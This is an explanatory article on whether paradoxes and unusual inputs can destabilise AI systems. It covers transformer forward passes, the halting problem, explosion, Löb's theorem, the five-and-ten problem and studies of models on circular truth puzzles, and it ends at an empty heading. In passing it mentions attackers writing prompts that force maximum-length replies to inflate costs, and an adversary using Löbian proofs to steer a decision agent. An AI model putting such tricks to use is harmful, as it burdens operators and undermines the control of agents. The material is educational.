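# Can a paradox or a strange input destabilise an AI system?

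## How a language model handles an input, and what can go wrong

A language model is a program that continues text. It computes which pieces of text are likely to follow the words so far, adds one of them, and repeats the process. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their makers have trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. Like other software, they sometimes fail on unusual inputs, including some that look harmless, such as a logical paradox, a rare string of characters, or a request to repeat one word forever. These failures differ in kind and cause, but the popular picture of them comes mostly from fiction, which shows essentially one kind.

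### The machine that a contradiction destroys

In Isaac Asimov's story "Liar!" (1941), a manufacturing fault produces a robot, Herbie, that can read minds. The First Law of Robotics forbids it to injure a human being, and Herbie counts hurt feelings as an injury, so it tells people what they want to hear. After these lies cause harm too, the psychologist Susan Calvin confronts Herbie with a question that it can neither answer nor leave unanswered without hurting two of her colleagues. She repeats the dilemma until Herbie screams and collapses permanently.

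Television writers took up the idea. In "I, Mudd", a 1967 *Star Trek* episode, Captain Kirk tells an android that everything Harry Mudd says is a lie, Mudd says "I am lying", and the android's mind burns out. The catchphrase "does not compute" came from the sitcom *My Living Doll* (1964) and spread with *Lost in Space* (1965), although the robot in *Lost in Space* only refused to continue until someone gave it a more logical order.

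In other stories, the machine gets stuck. In Asimov's *Runaround* (1942), a robot sent to fetch selenium from a pool on Mercury ends up in an endless loop, because its orders drive it towards the pool and an unusually strong rule of self-preservation drives it away. In Gordon Dickson's "The Monkey Wrench" (1951), a supposedly failsafe computer shuts down to concentrate on a paradox, according to a reader's summary in the forum question *looking for a short science fiction story about a computer*. In the video game *Portal 2*, however, one AI tries to destroy another with a paradox and fails, according to the Valve Developer Community.

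*Paradox and flowcharts* (Oxford University Press, 2015) explains that the sentence "This sentence is false" is true if and only if it is false, so it can be neither. A computer that had to settle the truth of every sentence before doing anything else would assume that the sentence is true, work out that it is then false, correct the assumption, work out that it is then true, and so on. This would disable the computer only if it repeated the procedure until the truth value settled, however many rounds that took, and nothing outside the procedure could interrupt it. Dickson's computer evidently meets both conditions. Whether a language model does depends on how it is built, and the easiest way to find out is to follow the sentence through one.

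### One prompt, step by step

A language model receives text as numbers, not letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with its number in a fixed vocabulary. A typical tokenizer would split "This sentence is false." into five tokens, one for each word and one for the full stop. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists vocabularies of 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. Models learn less about tokens that hardly occurred in their training, called glitch tokens, which a later section covers.

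The next steps are easiest to picture in a model that is tiny by current standards, such as Pythia-70m. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the model's dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 50,304 tokens, and its embedding matrix is a table with a row of 512 numbers for each token. The prompt's five tokens therefore become five lists of 512 numbers. Each list is its token's hidden state, which the model's six layers revise in turn.

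Each layer contains an attention mechanism, which lets information pass between tokens. For each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and each earlier one, then combines information from them according to those weights. The hidden state of "false" can therefore reflect that "sentence" appeared two places before it. Pythia-70m does this with eight attention heads in each layer, each working with 64 numbers per token. Each layer also contains a network that transforms every hidden state separately. After the sixth layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into 50,304 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary, and then converts the scores into probabilities. The whole computation, from the five input tokens to the set of probabilities, is called a forward pass.

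The simplest rule for choosing the next token, greedy decoding, always takes the most probable one, so the same input should give the same continuation every time, apart from small differences in the arithmetic. Most chatbots choose partly at random, and a setting called the temperature controls how much. The software divides each score *s* by the temperature *T* and makes the token's probability proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). If two candidates have scores of 3 and 1, the first is about 7 times as probable as the second at a temperature of 1, about 55 times at 0.5, and less than 3 times at 2. A low temperature is therefore close to greedy decoding, while a high one makes unlikely tokens more probable. The experiments in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) used 0.7 for every model. Users can't always change the temperature. According to AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a page about Anthropic's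 model on Amazon's cloud service, they must set it to 1.0 or leave it unset.

The model adds the chosen token to the end of the input, which is now six tokens long, and runs another forward pass to get the seventh. It repeats this until it selects the end token, a special vocabulary entry that marks the end of the output.

### Why a paradox cannot trap a forward pass

The architecture and the number of tokens determine how many multiplications, additions and other simple operations a forward pass performs. No step repeats until a result settles. "This sentence is false." and "This sentence is short." therefore take the same amount of computation if the tokenizer splits them into equally many tokens. A longer text takes more, but its meaning doesn't affect the amount. The model processes the liar sentence by passing five lists of numbers through six layers, without having to determine whether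 it is true.

Large models have many more layers, but the number is also fixed. Some of them, called mixture-of-experts models, use only a fraction of their parameters (the numbers adjusted in training) for each token. *Reflective Compositional Grounding for Natural-Language-to-SPARQL* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b activates 5.1 billion of its 116.8 billion parameters per token. The text influences which parameters are used, but puzzling text does not activate more of them.

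*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes a forward pass as a circuit. A circuit's depth is the number of steps on the longest path from an input to the output, and these steps have to happen one after another. A forward pass through a fixed number of layers has constant depth, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. The only way to get more depth is to produce a token and feed it back in.

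Because each pass has a fixed number of steps, the model can't get stuck in an endless calculation, but some problems need more successive steps than a single pass provides. He and colleagues tested small transformers (the type of network described above) on such a problem, which amounts to applying a series of rotations to an object with 60 possible orientations and naming the final one. The models had to answer without writing down any intermediate results. Models with two layers kept track of the orientation for about 8 rotations, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. On longer series, the smaller models still finished in the usual number of steps, but their answers were no better than guessing, which is right one time in 60.

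Some designs loosen the rule. *Thoughtbubbles* (2025) describes a method of "parallel thinking" that spends additional computation on the tokens where the model is most uncertain. Other experimental models send the hidden states through the same block of layers several times, but if the number of repetitions is fixed, the depth is still constant, as He and colleagues point out. To resemble the machine in the stories, a model would have to repeat its layers until the result stopped changing, with no maximum number of repetitions. A hardware or software fault can interrupt any calculation, but such a fault does not depend on whether a sentence contradicts itself.

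### The cycle that can run on

The outer cycle, in which the model writes one token after another, has no fixed length. The end token is one entry in the vocabulary. The model computes its probability afresh in every pass, and nothing in the mathematics guarantees that the model will ever select it. If the text so far makes more of the same text likely, the model can keep repeating it, as the section on repetition loops explains.

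The meaning of a prompt can also affect the total amount of computation through this cycle. A hard question may lead the model to write more, and every token it writes requires another pass. Developers use this deliberately in reasoning models, which are language models trained to write a long chain of intermediate steps before the answer, so that each step can build on the ones before. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that such steps extend what a transformer can compute. The gain is slight if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can recognise every pattern that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise, which is a clear new ability under standard assumptions of complexity theory.

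Experiments by He and colleagues support this. Small models that wrote down the orientation after each rotation solved every series they were given, up to 128 rotations long. When the researchers replaced those notes with filler, accuracy fell to chance. Larger reasoning models lost between 52 and 82 percentage points on mathematics tests when the researchers erased their chains of reasoning. The models relied on these steps, so a developer cannot remove the open-ended part of the process to avoid its risks without also losing accuracy.

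Developers can limit how long a response runs. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, a guide for programmers who use Claude, lists the ways a response may end. Normally, the model finishes by itself. Otherwise, the response may reach the token cap, which is the operator's limit on its length, or fill the context window, which is the maximum number of tokens, input and output together, that the model can handle at once. The system also limits repeated tool calls. When Claude keeps calling tools on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, the system pauses after ten rounds by default.

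These limits are generous. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives a context window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum output of 128,000, and Anthropic's *Models overview* gives almost the same figures for Claude Fable 5.2. At OpenAI's standard price of $50 per million output tokens, a reply of the maximum length would cost $6.40. That is a nuisance in one conversation but a serious expense in a hundred thousand, which is why some attackers write prompts to produce such replies. Unlike the machine in "Runaround", though, these models have a token cap, which limits the cost of each reply.

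### Four ways to fail

People often say that a prompt "broke" a chatbot, and the word covers at least four different events.

In a crash, the program stops or returns an error, and the user gets no answer. For example, a chat window may show "server error" instead of a reply. Anthropic keeps such errors separate from its list of stop reasons, because an error means that the request failed, whereas a reply that reached its length limit counts as a successful but incomplete response.

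Output without end occurs when the software works normally but the model never selects the end token, so it keeps writing until it reaches some limit, such as a cap set by the service. For example, a model asked for a few cat names might still be listing them after three thousand entries.

Degenerate output is text that no longer serves the request. A summary of a meeting may begin sensibly and then turn into scraps of a product catalogue or strings of words with no grammar. Endless repetition is also degenerate, so a reply can be both degenerate and endless. Degenerate output and endless output still need separate names because they need different remedies. A token cap will stop a reply that repeats itself endlessly, but it won't prevent twenty words of nonsense that end on their own.

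The last of the four is the fluent error, a reply that is grammatical, relevant, complete, and wrong. For example, a user asks what day of the week a date falls on, and the model answers "Tuesday" when the day is a Thursday. This failure is the hardest to detect from outside, since the software reports a normal ending and the prose shows no sign of trouble. It should be expected when a question requires more steps than the model has taken. Herbie fell silent because every answer was forbidden, but a forward pass always yields probabilities for a next token, so the model will write something, which may be an admission that it does not know or a fluent mistake.

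## What logic says about machines and self-reference

Between 1931 and 1955, logicians proved several theorems about self-reference, which occurs when a statement, question or program is about itself, either directly or through a cycle of others. The theorems set limits on what machines can do. They also show what a paradox would do to a machine that reasons by strict logical rules, the kind most of the stories seem to assume.

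### A question with no right answer

Suppose that a machine can answer only "yes" or "no", and someone asks it, "Will your answer to this question be no?"

| Machine's response | Correct answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | No, because it answered "yes" | The machine is wrong |
| "No" | Yes, because it answered "no" | The machine is wrong |
| Silence | No, because it never answered "no" | The machine makes no error but leaves the question open |

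Even a machine that could predict its own output perfectly would fail, because giving an answer changes which answer is correct. A bystander who knows what the machine will do can answer correctly, but would also fail if the question were about the bystander's own answer.

The machine must therefore either make a mistake or abstain, but neither harms it. It can print "yes" as easily here as for any other question. It would get stuck only if, like the computer in Dickson's story, it had to settle the question before doing anything else.

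Turing (1950) discussed a more general version of this result. For any machine that answers yes/no questions, there are some it will answer wrongly or not at all, however much time it has. His example described a machine and asked whether it would ever answer "yes" to any question. The machine being asked will fail on this question if it is related in a certain simple way to the machine described. Some critics took this as proof that human minds are superior. Turing replied that nobody had shown that people are free of such limits, and that a question one machine cannot answer correctly may be easy for another.

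Turing also distinguished "errors of functioning", which are mechanical or electrical faults, from "errors of conclusion", such as typing a false sentence. The theorem implies that a machine will make errors of conclusion or give no answer, but it gives no reason to expect errors of functioning.

### The halting problem

The best-known limit of this kind concerns programs that examine other programs. Some programs finish and others run forever, and programmers would like a checker that could always tell which. The halting problem is the task of determining whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. No program can solve it in every case. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, set out the usual argument:

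1. Suppose that there is a checker that always reports correctly whether a program stops when it receives its own code as input.
2. Write a program *q* that takes the code of any program *p*, runs the checker on it, and then does the opposite of what the checker reports. If the report is that *p* stops, *q* goes into an endless loop. If the report is that *p* runs forever, *q* stops at once.
3. Run *q* on its own code. If the checker reports that *q* stops, *q* runs forever. If it reports that *q* runs forever, *q* stops.
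4. The checker is wrong in both cases, so a checker that is always right cannot exist.

Hamkins and Nenu point out that Turing's 1936 paper contains neither the halting problem nor this argument, although most textbooks credit it with the result. Turing's machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that no program can always determine whether another will ever print a given symbol, and the halting result follows easily from that. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis gave the halting problem its name in 1958.

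Anyone can build *q* with an imperfect checker. Suppose the checker runs a program for a million steps and, if the program is still going, reports that it never stops. When *q* runs on its own code, the checker simulates *q*. The simulated *q* begins by running the checker, which needs at least a million steps, so the simulation runs out of time. The checker reports that *q* never stops, and *q* then stops. The report is wrong, although every part of the program worked as designed. A checker with no time limit would never report anything, because it would simulate *q* running the checker, which would simulate *q* again, without end.

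The theorem applies only when there is no bound on the running time. A checker can always determine whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for that long. The trick with *q* then fails because the checker needs more than a million steps, so *q* is still waiting for the report after a million steps. The checker correctly reports that *q* does not stop within a million steps, even though *q* stops soon afterwards.

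A language model with a token cap is a bounded program, so it halts on every prompt. Turing stated explicitly that his result concerned a computer "with an infinite capacity".

The halting problem still limits language models. No method can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop, so a language model will give a wrong answer or no answer for some programs. A model that can write and run programs may also start one that never finishes, so operators set time limits on the programs it runs.

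### How one contradiction can prove everything

Contradictions are more dangerous to an automatic theorem prover, a program that derives conclusions from stored statements by the rules of logic. Suppose that a hospital's database contains the statement "Ward 3 is open" (A) and also its negation (not-A), because two clerks entered different information. Let B be any other statement, such as "Every patient is allergic to penicillin". In classical logic, the standard logic of mathematics, the prover can derive B in three lines:

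1. A, and also not-A. (The database contains both.)
2. Not-A or B. (An "or" statement is true if at least one part is true, and not-A is in the database.)
3. B. (A rules out the first part of line 2, which leaves the second.)

Logicians call this the principle of explosion. The argument dates from the twelfth century, according to *Paraconsistent Logics*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) names William of Soissons as its discoverer. The encyclopedia entry adds that large databases often contain contradictions, because of typing errors or conflicting sources, and that no general algorithm can find them all. Those that remain can produce false answers to unrelated queries.

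Many provers test a statement by adding its negation to the database and searching for a contradiction. If the database already contained a contradiction, the prover may find that instead and report that it has proved the statement. The user could then get an orderly proof that every patient is allergic to penicillin, and another that none is. Whether this happens with a particular query depends on the order of the search. The software keeps running normally, so the failure is more like a convincing wrong answer than a crash.

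A paradox can supply the contradiction if the prover accepts two natural rules about truth, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Liar Paradox* (2011) calls capture and release. Capture allows the step from a sentence to the claim that the sentence is true, and release allows the step back. Let L be the sentence "L is not true". If L is true, release gives L, so L is not true. If L is not true, then L holds, so capture gives that L is true. In classical logic, L must be either true or not true, so the prover can derive that it is both. A prover with these rules is therefore vulnerable to Captain Kirk's trick, but instead of burning out, it would be able to prove any statement, by explosion.

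The logician Haskell Curry found in 1942 that a paradox can have this effect without using the word "not". In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Curry’s Paradox* (2017), slightly shortened here, K is the sentence "If K is true, then all numbers are prime":

1. Suppose that K is true.
2. Then, by the meaning of K, if K is true, all numbers are prime.
3. From 1 and 2, all numbers are prime.
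4. Lines 1 to 3 show that if K is true, all numbers are prime.
5. Line 4 is K itself, so K is true.
6. From 4 and 5, all numbers are prime.

Any other claim could take the place of the one about prime numbers, so this argument also proves everything.

One remedy is to restrict the rules about truth. Alfred Tarski proposed in the 1930s that a language should not contain its own truth predicate. Statements about which of its sentences are true belong to a second, richer language, and statements about truth in that language belong to a third. Nobody can then write L or K. But even "It is true that it is true that 2 + 2 = 4" needs two different words for "true", one for each level. Many later theories use a single word but apply capture and release only to certain sentences, such as those that do not mention truth. L and K are then grammatical, but the prover cannot derive anything harmful from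 them. The next section covers Saul Kripke's account, which leaves the liar sentence without a truth value.

Paraconsistent logics keep the truth rules and give up explosion instead. In Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox, a sentence can be both true and false. If A is both, then "not-A or B" is true because not-A is true, even when B is only false. The truth of A no longer rules out not-A, so line 3 of the explosion argument fails. With such a logic, the contradiction about Ward 3 would not spread to the patients' allergies.

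This does not resolve Curry's paradox, which involves no negation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, several prominent paraconsistent logics still prove everything if they allow sentences like K. Logicians who want unrestricted truth rules must therefore also change the rules for "if". Some object that line 3 uses the supposition in line 1 twice, once directly and once through line 2, and reject logics that count the two uses as one. Others reject the final step, from "if K is true, then B" and "K is true" to B. Both changes disrupt ordinary reasoning, which relies on these rules constantly. For a practical prover, it is usually simpler to leave out a general truth predicate, which an application such as a hospital database does not require.

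### Löb's theorem

A system without a truth predicate can still express statements about what it can prove, as long as it contains enough arithmetic to represent its own proofs as numbers. If "provable" replaces "true" in Curry's sentence, the result is a theorem instead of a paradox. Martin Löb published it in 1955. It states that if a system can prove "if P is provable, then P", it can also prove P. In symbols, with □ for "it is provable that":

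□(□P → P) → □P

According to an essay in Inference, a system can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for those P that it can prove anyway. For example, a consistent system cannot prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", because it could then prove that 0 = 1. This limit is surprising because, if a system proves only true statements, "if P is provable, then P" is true for every P.

The proof resembles Curry's argument. Let K now be the sentence "If K is provable, then P". Suppose that K is provable. The system can check the proof, so it can also prove that K is provable, and by combining this with K it can prove P. P then follows from our assumption that if P is provable, then P. This shows that if K is provable, then P, which is K itself. The system can carry out this reasoning, so it can prove K, and therefore P. In Curry's argument, a sentence and the claim that it is true are interchangeable,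 whereas Löb's proof needs a special assumption to get from the provability of P to P.

Löb's theorem is a problem for formal models of agents that reason about their own beliefs. Suppose an agent believes that it never believes a contradiction. It then also believes "if I believe that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it considers the first part false. If its beliefs follow the same rules as provability, the theorem implies that it believes 0 = 1. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent in this way once they allow self-referential sentences, and proposes two logics that avoid the problem.

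### The five-and-ten problem

An agent can also make a bad decision because of Löb's theorem, even if its logic is consistent. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and whose only goal is to get as much money as possible. It knows its own code and that of its environment, which pays out whichever sum the agent takes. The agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of the form "If I take $5, I get *x*, and if I take $10, I get *y*", where *x* is greater than *y*. If it finds one, it takes $5. Otherwise, it takes $10.

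It seems that no such proof should exist. But if the search is long enough, the agent always takes $5. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes $5, it gets $5, and if it takes $10, it gets $0". The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose that P is provable. The agent will find a proof and take $5.
2. The environment will pay $5, so the first half of P is true.
3. The agent will not take $10, so the second half is also true, because classical logic counts an "if" statement as true whenever its first part is false.
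4. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
5. The agent's proof system can verify lines 1 to 4. By Löb's theorem, it can therefore prove P.
6. The agent finds the proof and takes $5.

Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof. P is true only because the agent acts on it, and it gives no information about what would have happened if the agent had taken $10. More thinking does not correct the mistake. The agent finishes its search and makes its choice without crashing or running forever, but it ends up with $5 less than it could have had.

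The result depends partly on the agent's code, which makes $10 the default and $5 the response to a proof. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for any proof about the two payoffs, starting with the shortest, and then takes the better option. It takes $10 in this simple environment because there is a short proof that each choice pays its face value. If the environment's code is more complicated but pays the same amounts, that proof gets longer but the spurious proof barely changes in length, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

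Limited computing power does not necessarily prevent such reasoning either. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb’s theorem for systems with limited memory and speed. He used it mainly to show that programs that can prove things about each other can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

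The closest thing to Kirk's method appears in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020). If an agent always takes an action when shown a proof that it will, an adversary can make it take any action by supplying a proof based on Löb's theorem. The remedy is for the agent to do something else when shown such a proof. If it would respond to a proof that it will take $5 by taking $10, a consistent system cannot contain that proof, because the proof's existence would make its conclusion false.

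Other remedies work less well. One is to make the agent slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, but Demski and Garrabrant object that this doesn't make its expectations sensible. For example, an agent might think it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It would then expect turning right to end badly, so it would always turn left. Another remedy is to force the agent to try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the real consequences. This often helps, but a random act can have different consequences from a settled policy. If an agent applies to be a security guard and the employer can read its code, the employer might forgive one random theft but would not hire an agent with a general policy of stealing.

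Demski and Garrabrant do not expect real intelligent machines to fail in this way. They use the problem to show that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of how an agent should reason about actions it will not take, although people take the $10 without such an account.

### Why a language model is built differently

The vulnerable designs have a rule that commits them to the result of a logical procedure. The computer in the stories must settle a sentence's truth before it does anything else, the classical prover accepts whatever follows from its database, and the agent in the five-and-ten problem acts on any proof of the right form. Self-reference destabilises these designs by determining the result or by preventing the procedure from ending.

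The rule of explosion does not apply to a language model. The sentences in a prompt affect the probabilities of the next token, but they are not axioms whose consequences the model must accept. If explosion did apply, language models would have been useless from the start, because the text they learn from is full of contradictions. A model also does not look for proofs about its own behaviour before it chooses a token.

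A model can still write out Curry's argument and accept the conclusion, which would be an error of conclusion in Turing's sense. Finding out how often models make such mistakes requires experiments rather than logic. The lack of strict rules also means that nothing in the architecture stops a model from contradicting itself.

Some systems combine a language model with a classical theorem prover. If the model translates a self-contradictory document into axioms, the prover can derive any conclusion from them, and the model may report that conclusion to the user as proved.

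## Liar sentences and circular statements put to language models

In *When Language Describes the Impossible*, Lee (2026) gave liar sentences and other strange statements to Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. The 85 statements came from 17 philosophical cases, including a barber who shaves all and only the villagers who do not shave themselves, a figure that is both a square and a circle, and a ship that is supposedly still the same after every plank is replaced. The model had to label each statement as coherent, contradictory, paradoxical or underdetermined, and explain its choice in one sentence.

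The paradoxes did not disable the model, which labelled 31 of the 32 correctly. But it also labelled as paradoxes 12 of the 24 plain contradictions, 7 of the 12 underdetermined statements and 8 of the 17 coherent ones. Overall, only 55% of its labels were right. A model that calls most odd statements paradoxes will catch nearly all the real ones, so a better test is a statement that resembles a paradox but has a definite answer.

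### Circular statements with exactly one solution

Suppose that three people each make one statement:

- A says that at least one of the other two statements is true.
- B says that C's statement is false.
- C says that the other two statements are both false.

Whether A's statement is true depends on B's and C's, and whether C's is true depends on A's, but only one combination works. If C's statement were true, A's would have to be false. But A's is true if at least one of the others is, and C's would be one. C's statement is therefore false, which makes B's true, and that makes A's true. This is consistent, because C's statement is false when A's and B's are both true.

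In 1975, the philosopher Saul Kripke proposed another way to evaluate such statements that involves no suppositions. At first, no statement about truth has a value. In each round, a statement becomes true or false if the values found so far are enough to settle it, and the rounds continue until nothing changes. "Snow is white" gets its value from the facts, and "It is true that snow is white" gets its value a round later. Kripke called a sentence grounded if it receives a value in this way. The liar sentence never does, because the procedure would already need the sentence's value to work it out. Neither does "This sentence is true", although calling it either true or false leads to no contradiction.

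The three statements above are also ungrounded. The truth value of A depends on B and C, that of B depends on C, and that of C depends on A and B, so none of them can be the first to get a value. Kripke's procedure gives none of them a truth value, but supposing values and checking them finds the solution. Such a system has a right answer that a careful reader can find, unlike the yes/no question in the previous section, which the machine could not answer correctly.

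Bae (2026) tested language models on systems of this kind in *When Self-Reference Fails to Close*, a preprint retitled *Phantom Paradoxes* in its October revision. A phantom paradox is a contradiction that a model reports where none exists. The revised study centres on 56 circular systems that each have exactly one solution but that Kripke's procedure cannot settle in a finite number of steps.

Bae compared each system with two twins. The grounded twin replaces the references that make the system circular with fixed values taken from the solution. In the example, C would refer to two items that the puzzle gives as true instead of to A and B. C's statement is then false in the first round, B's is true in the second, and A's is true in the third. The solution is the same and the wording barely changes. The constraint twin keeps the logic but contains no statements about the truth of other statements.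 The example could become a puzzle about three lamps, in which A is on exactly when at least one of the others is on, B is on exactly when C is off, and C is on exactly when the others are both off.

Circular talk about truth is also rare in ordinary text, and models tend to do worse on improbable text. To rule out this explanation, Bae measured the probability each model assigned to the prompts and looked for additional grounded controls with about the same probability. Bae found matches for at least 131 of the 144 circular prompts in each of three models, but for only 26 in the fourth.

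The models were Google's Gemma 2 9B, Meta's Llama 3.2 11B and Llama 3.3 70B, and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-8B. The prompt told them to use only the values true and false, so they could not answer, as Kripke does, that a statement has no value. It also told them to consider every possible assignment and to say whether a given item was true, false, underdetermined or inconsistent. Bae had noticed the effect in a small pilot and fixed the hypothesis and the main analysis before the models gave their first answers.

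### Phantom paradoxes

The percentages in this table follow from Bae's counts. The circular systems and grounded twins came in two wordings, which the table combines.

| Model | "Inconsistent": circular | "Inconsistent": grounded twin | "Inconsistent": constraint twin | Correct: circular | Correct: grounded twin | Correct: constraint twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 62% | 4% | 4% | 17% | 71% | 13% |
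| Llama 3.2 11B | 55% | 44% | 23% | 16% | 38% | 20% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 52% | 8% | 4% | 30% | 83% | 9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 13% | 1% | 5% | 64% | 98% | 30% |
| All four | 45% | 14% | 9% | 32% | 72% | 18% |

On average, the models answered "inconsistent" 31.0 percentage points more often for the circular systems than for their grounded twins, and 36.4 points more often than for their constraint twins. Every "inconsistent" answer was wrong because all the systems have a solution.

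When the puzzles didn't mention truth, the models rarely reported a contradiction, but they solved even fewer of them, as the last column shows. Circular logic seems to have been enough to defeat the models, much as circular groups of stones defeat the Go programs described in a later section. Mentioning truth mainly changed which wrong answer they gave. The models were also poor at recognising real contradictions. Bae included some ordinary constraint puzzles that have no solution, and the four models recognised this in only 3 of 32 answers.

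Lee suggests one possible reason is that the examples that teach a model to act as an assistant may use "paradox" as a stock response to puzzling claims. Text that discusses circular statements about truth is usually about paradoxes, so it is likely to continue with "this is contradictory". Neither study tested this explanation directly.

Most of the failures were wrong answers in fluent prose. Qwen reached the 4,096-token cap in 90 of its 830 replies and Llama 3.2 11B in 42 of 817, while the other two models never reached it. Qwen gave no readable final answer to 18 of 112 circular prompts, 1 of 112 grounded ones and 15 of 56 constraint twins. The constraint twins contain no statements about truth, so difficult logic explains the unfinished answers better than paradox does. The only malfunction Bae describes was in the hardware. Two graphics processors corrupted the data passing between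 them, and a safety check stopped the program before Llama 3.3 70B had answered anything.

Individual answers were not very stable. When Bae reran 256 prompts one at a time, 81 of the final answers changed. All the models used greedy decoding, but tiny arithmetic differences that depend on which prompts the hardware processes together can still change a long answer. The gap between circular and grounded systems did not shrink in the rerun, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single reply.

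The main set also cannot show whether circularity or the lack of grounding causes the trouble, because every circular system in it is ungrounded. A second set of self-referential sentences, only some of them grounded, provides some evidence that grounding matters. That set has only 16 families of wordings, and they are not logically independent.

These percentages are not a reliable guide to the best current models. Bae, working alone, tested four open models of modest ability, in English and with one prompt format, and says that closed or reasoning models may behave differently. There is some reason to expect better results from them. Three statements allow only eight combinations of true and false, so a model that writes out and checks all eight will find the solution. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, also had one of the two smallest gaps between circular and grounded systems.

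In another experiment, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) gave seven larger commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 50 paradoxical tasks, such as proving that 1 + 1 = 3 while confirming that this is false. Their paper, *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, scored only how much self-awareness the replies expressed, not the models' logic.

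### What happens inside the model

The first version of Bae's preprint made a more dramatic claim, that paradoxes disturb a model's internal workings. It used 300 prompts and the same four models. One of its main measures was the effective rank of attention, which is roughly the number of independent patterns in a layer's attention. The rank was higher for paradoxes than for simple factual statements in all four models, by 1.3 to 4.2 standard deviations, although the smallest difference did not pass the study's significance test.

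Bae reported a rise in attention rank under paradox, which means that attention was more spread out, and explicitly distinguished this from a collapse. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, nevertheless cite the preprint for an "attention-rank collapse".

Even the rise in attention rank did not appear in the better-controlled experiment. The original prompts differed in logic but also in length and wording, which can both affect the rank. The first version already gave reason for doubt, because paradoxes differed from harmless self-reference in 281 of 397 comparisons, but from hard, solvable problems in only 56. For the revision, Bae predicted that circular systems would produce a higher attention rank than their grounded twins and larger changes to the hidden states in the late layers, as if the model's answer kept changing. The late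 layers showed no difference. The attention rank was about 0.001 lower for the circular systems, on a scale with a maximum of 1, and the direction of the difference varied between models.

One prediction about the models' internals did hold. Bae used 128 arithmetic statements to find a direction in each model's hidden states that separates true from false. At the end of each question, the hidden state leaned 0.31 standard deviations less towards the correct answer for circular systems than for grounded twins. However, the signal was about as weak for the constraint twins, which the models rarely called inconsistent. A weak signal may help to explain the models' wrong answers, but it cannot by itself explain why they reported a contradiction.

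The first version also reported that between 36% and 63% of replies to paradoxes were contradictory, compared with 2.5% to 15% for ordinary statements. A program counted a reply as contradictory if it contained both affirmative and negative words. A good explanation of the liar sentence would also contain both, because explaining it requires saying that if the sentence is true, it is false. The figures are therefore poor evidence that the models were confused.

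Lee also trained a simple classifier to tell coherent statements from the rest using Gemma 3's hidden state just before its answer. At the 18th of the 34 layers, the classifier's average accuracy over the two groups was 79%, compared with 67% for the model's own labels and 50% for guessing. Classifiers that saw only the length or wording of the statements scored no higher than 54%. The hidden states thus contained more information about coherence than the model's answers reflected, but this does not prove that Gemma has a concept of impossibility or that it uses the information. Lee had written all the coherent statements as controls to match the strange ones, so the classifier may have picked up on something else the controls had in common.

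### A model that reviews its own answers

Self-reference can also arise when a model reads its own earlier output, as in the many applications that have a model check and improve its first answer. If the model behaved like the machine that tries to settle the liar sentence, it might change its answer in every round and never finish.

DeVilling (2025), in *The Mirror Loop*, found that models tend to change their answers less and less as they repeatedly revise them. The study tested GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash on arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection tasks, in 144 sequences of ten rounds each. In half of the sequences, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. The other half included one outside check, such as a calculation, in the third round.

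DeVilling measured change by edit distance, the proportion of the text that must be altered to turn one version into the next. Without outside checks, this distance fell from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in the sixth and seventh, a drop of 55%. The drop was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku, 59% for GPT-4o mini and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Accuracy in arithmetic and coding stayed the same or fell slightly.

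A correct answer should stop changing, so smaller changes are not a fault in themselves. But the models also settled on wrong answers while they kept polishing the wording, which left fluent errors that survived review. The effect is only a tendency, since 9 of GPT-4o mini's 24 unchecked sequences met the study's main criterion for coming to a standstill.

The amount of change rose by 28% after the outside check. DeVilling takes this as a sign that contact with the world restarts the process. But any new information gives a model something new to write about, so more change does not necessarily mean a better answer. The three models were also small, inexpensive and now well out of date.

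A related weakness may explain why self-review achieves so little. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) describes how models reliably correct an error when the prompt attributes it to someone else, but miss the same error in their own output. A developer can therefore get a more useful review by supplying outside evidence, such as the result of running the code.

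### Two copies of Claude in conversation

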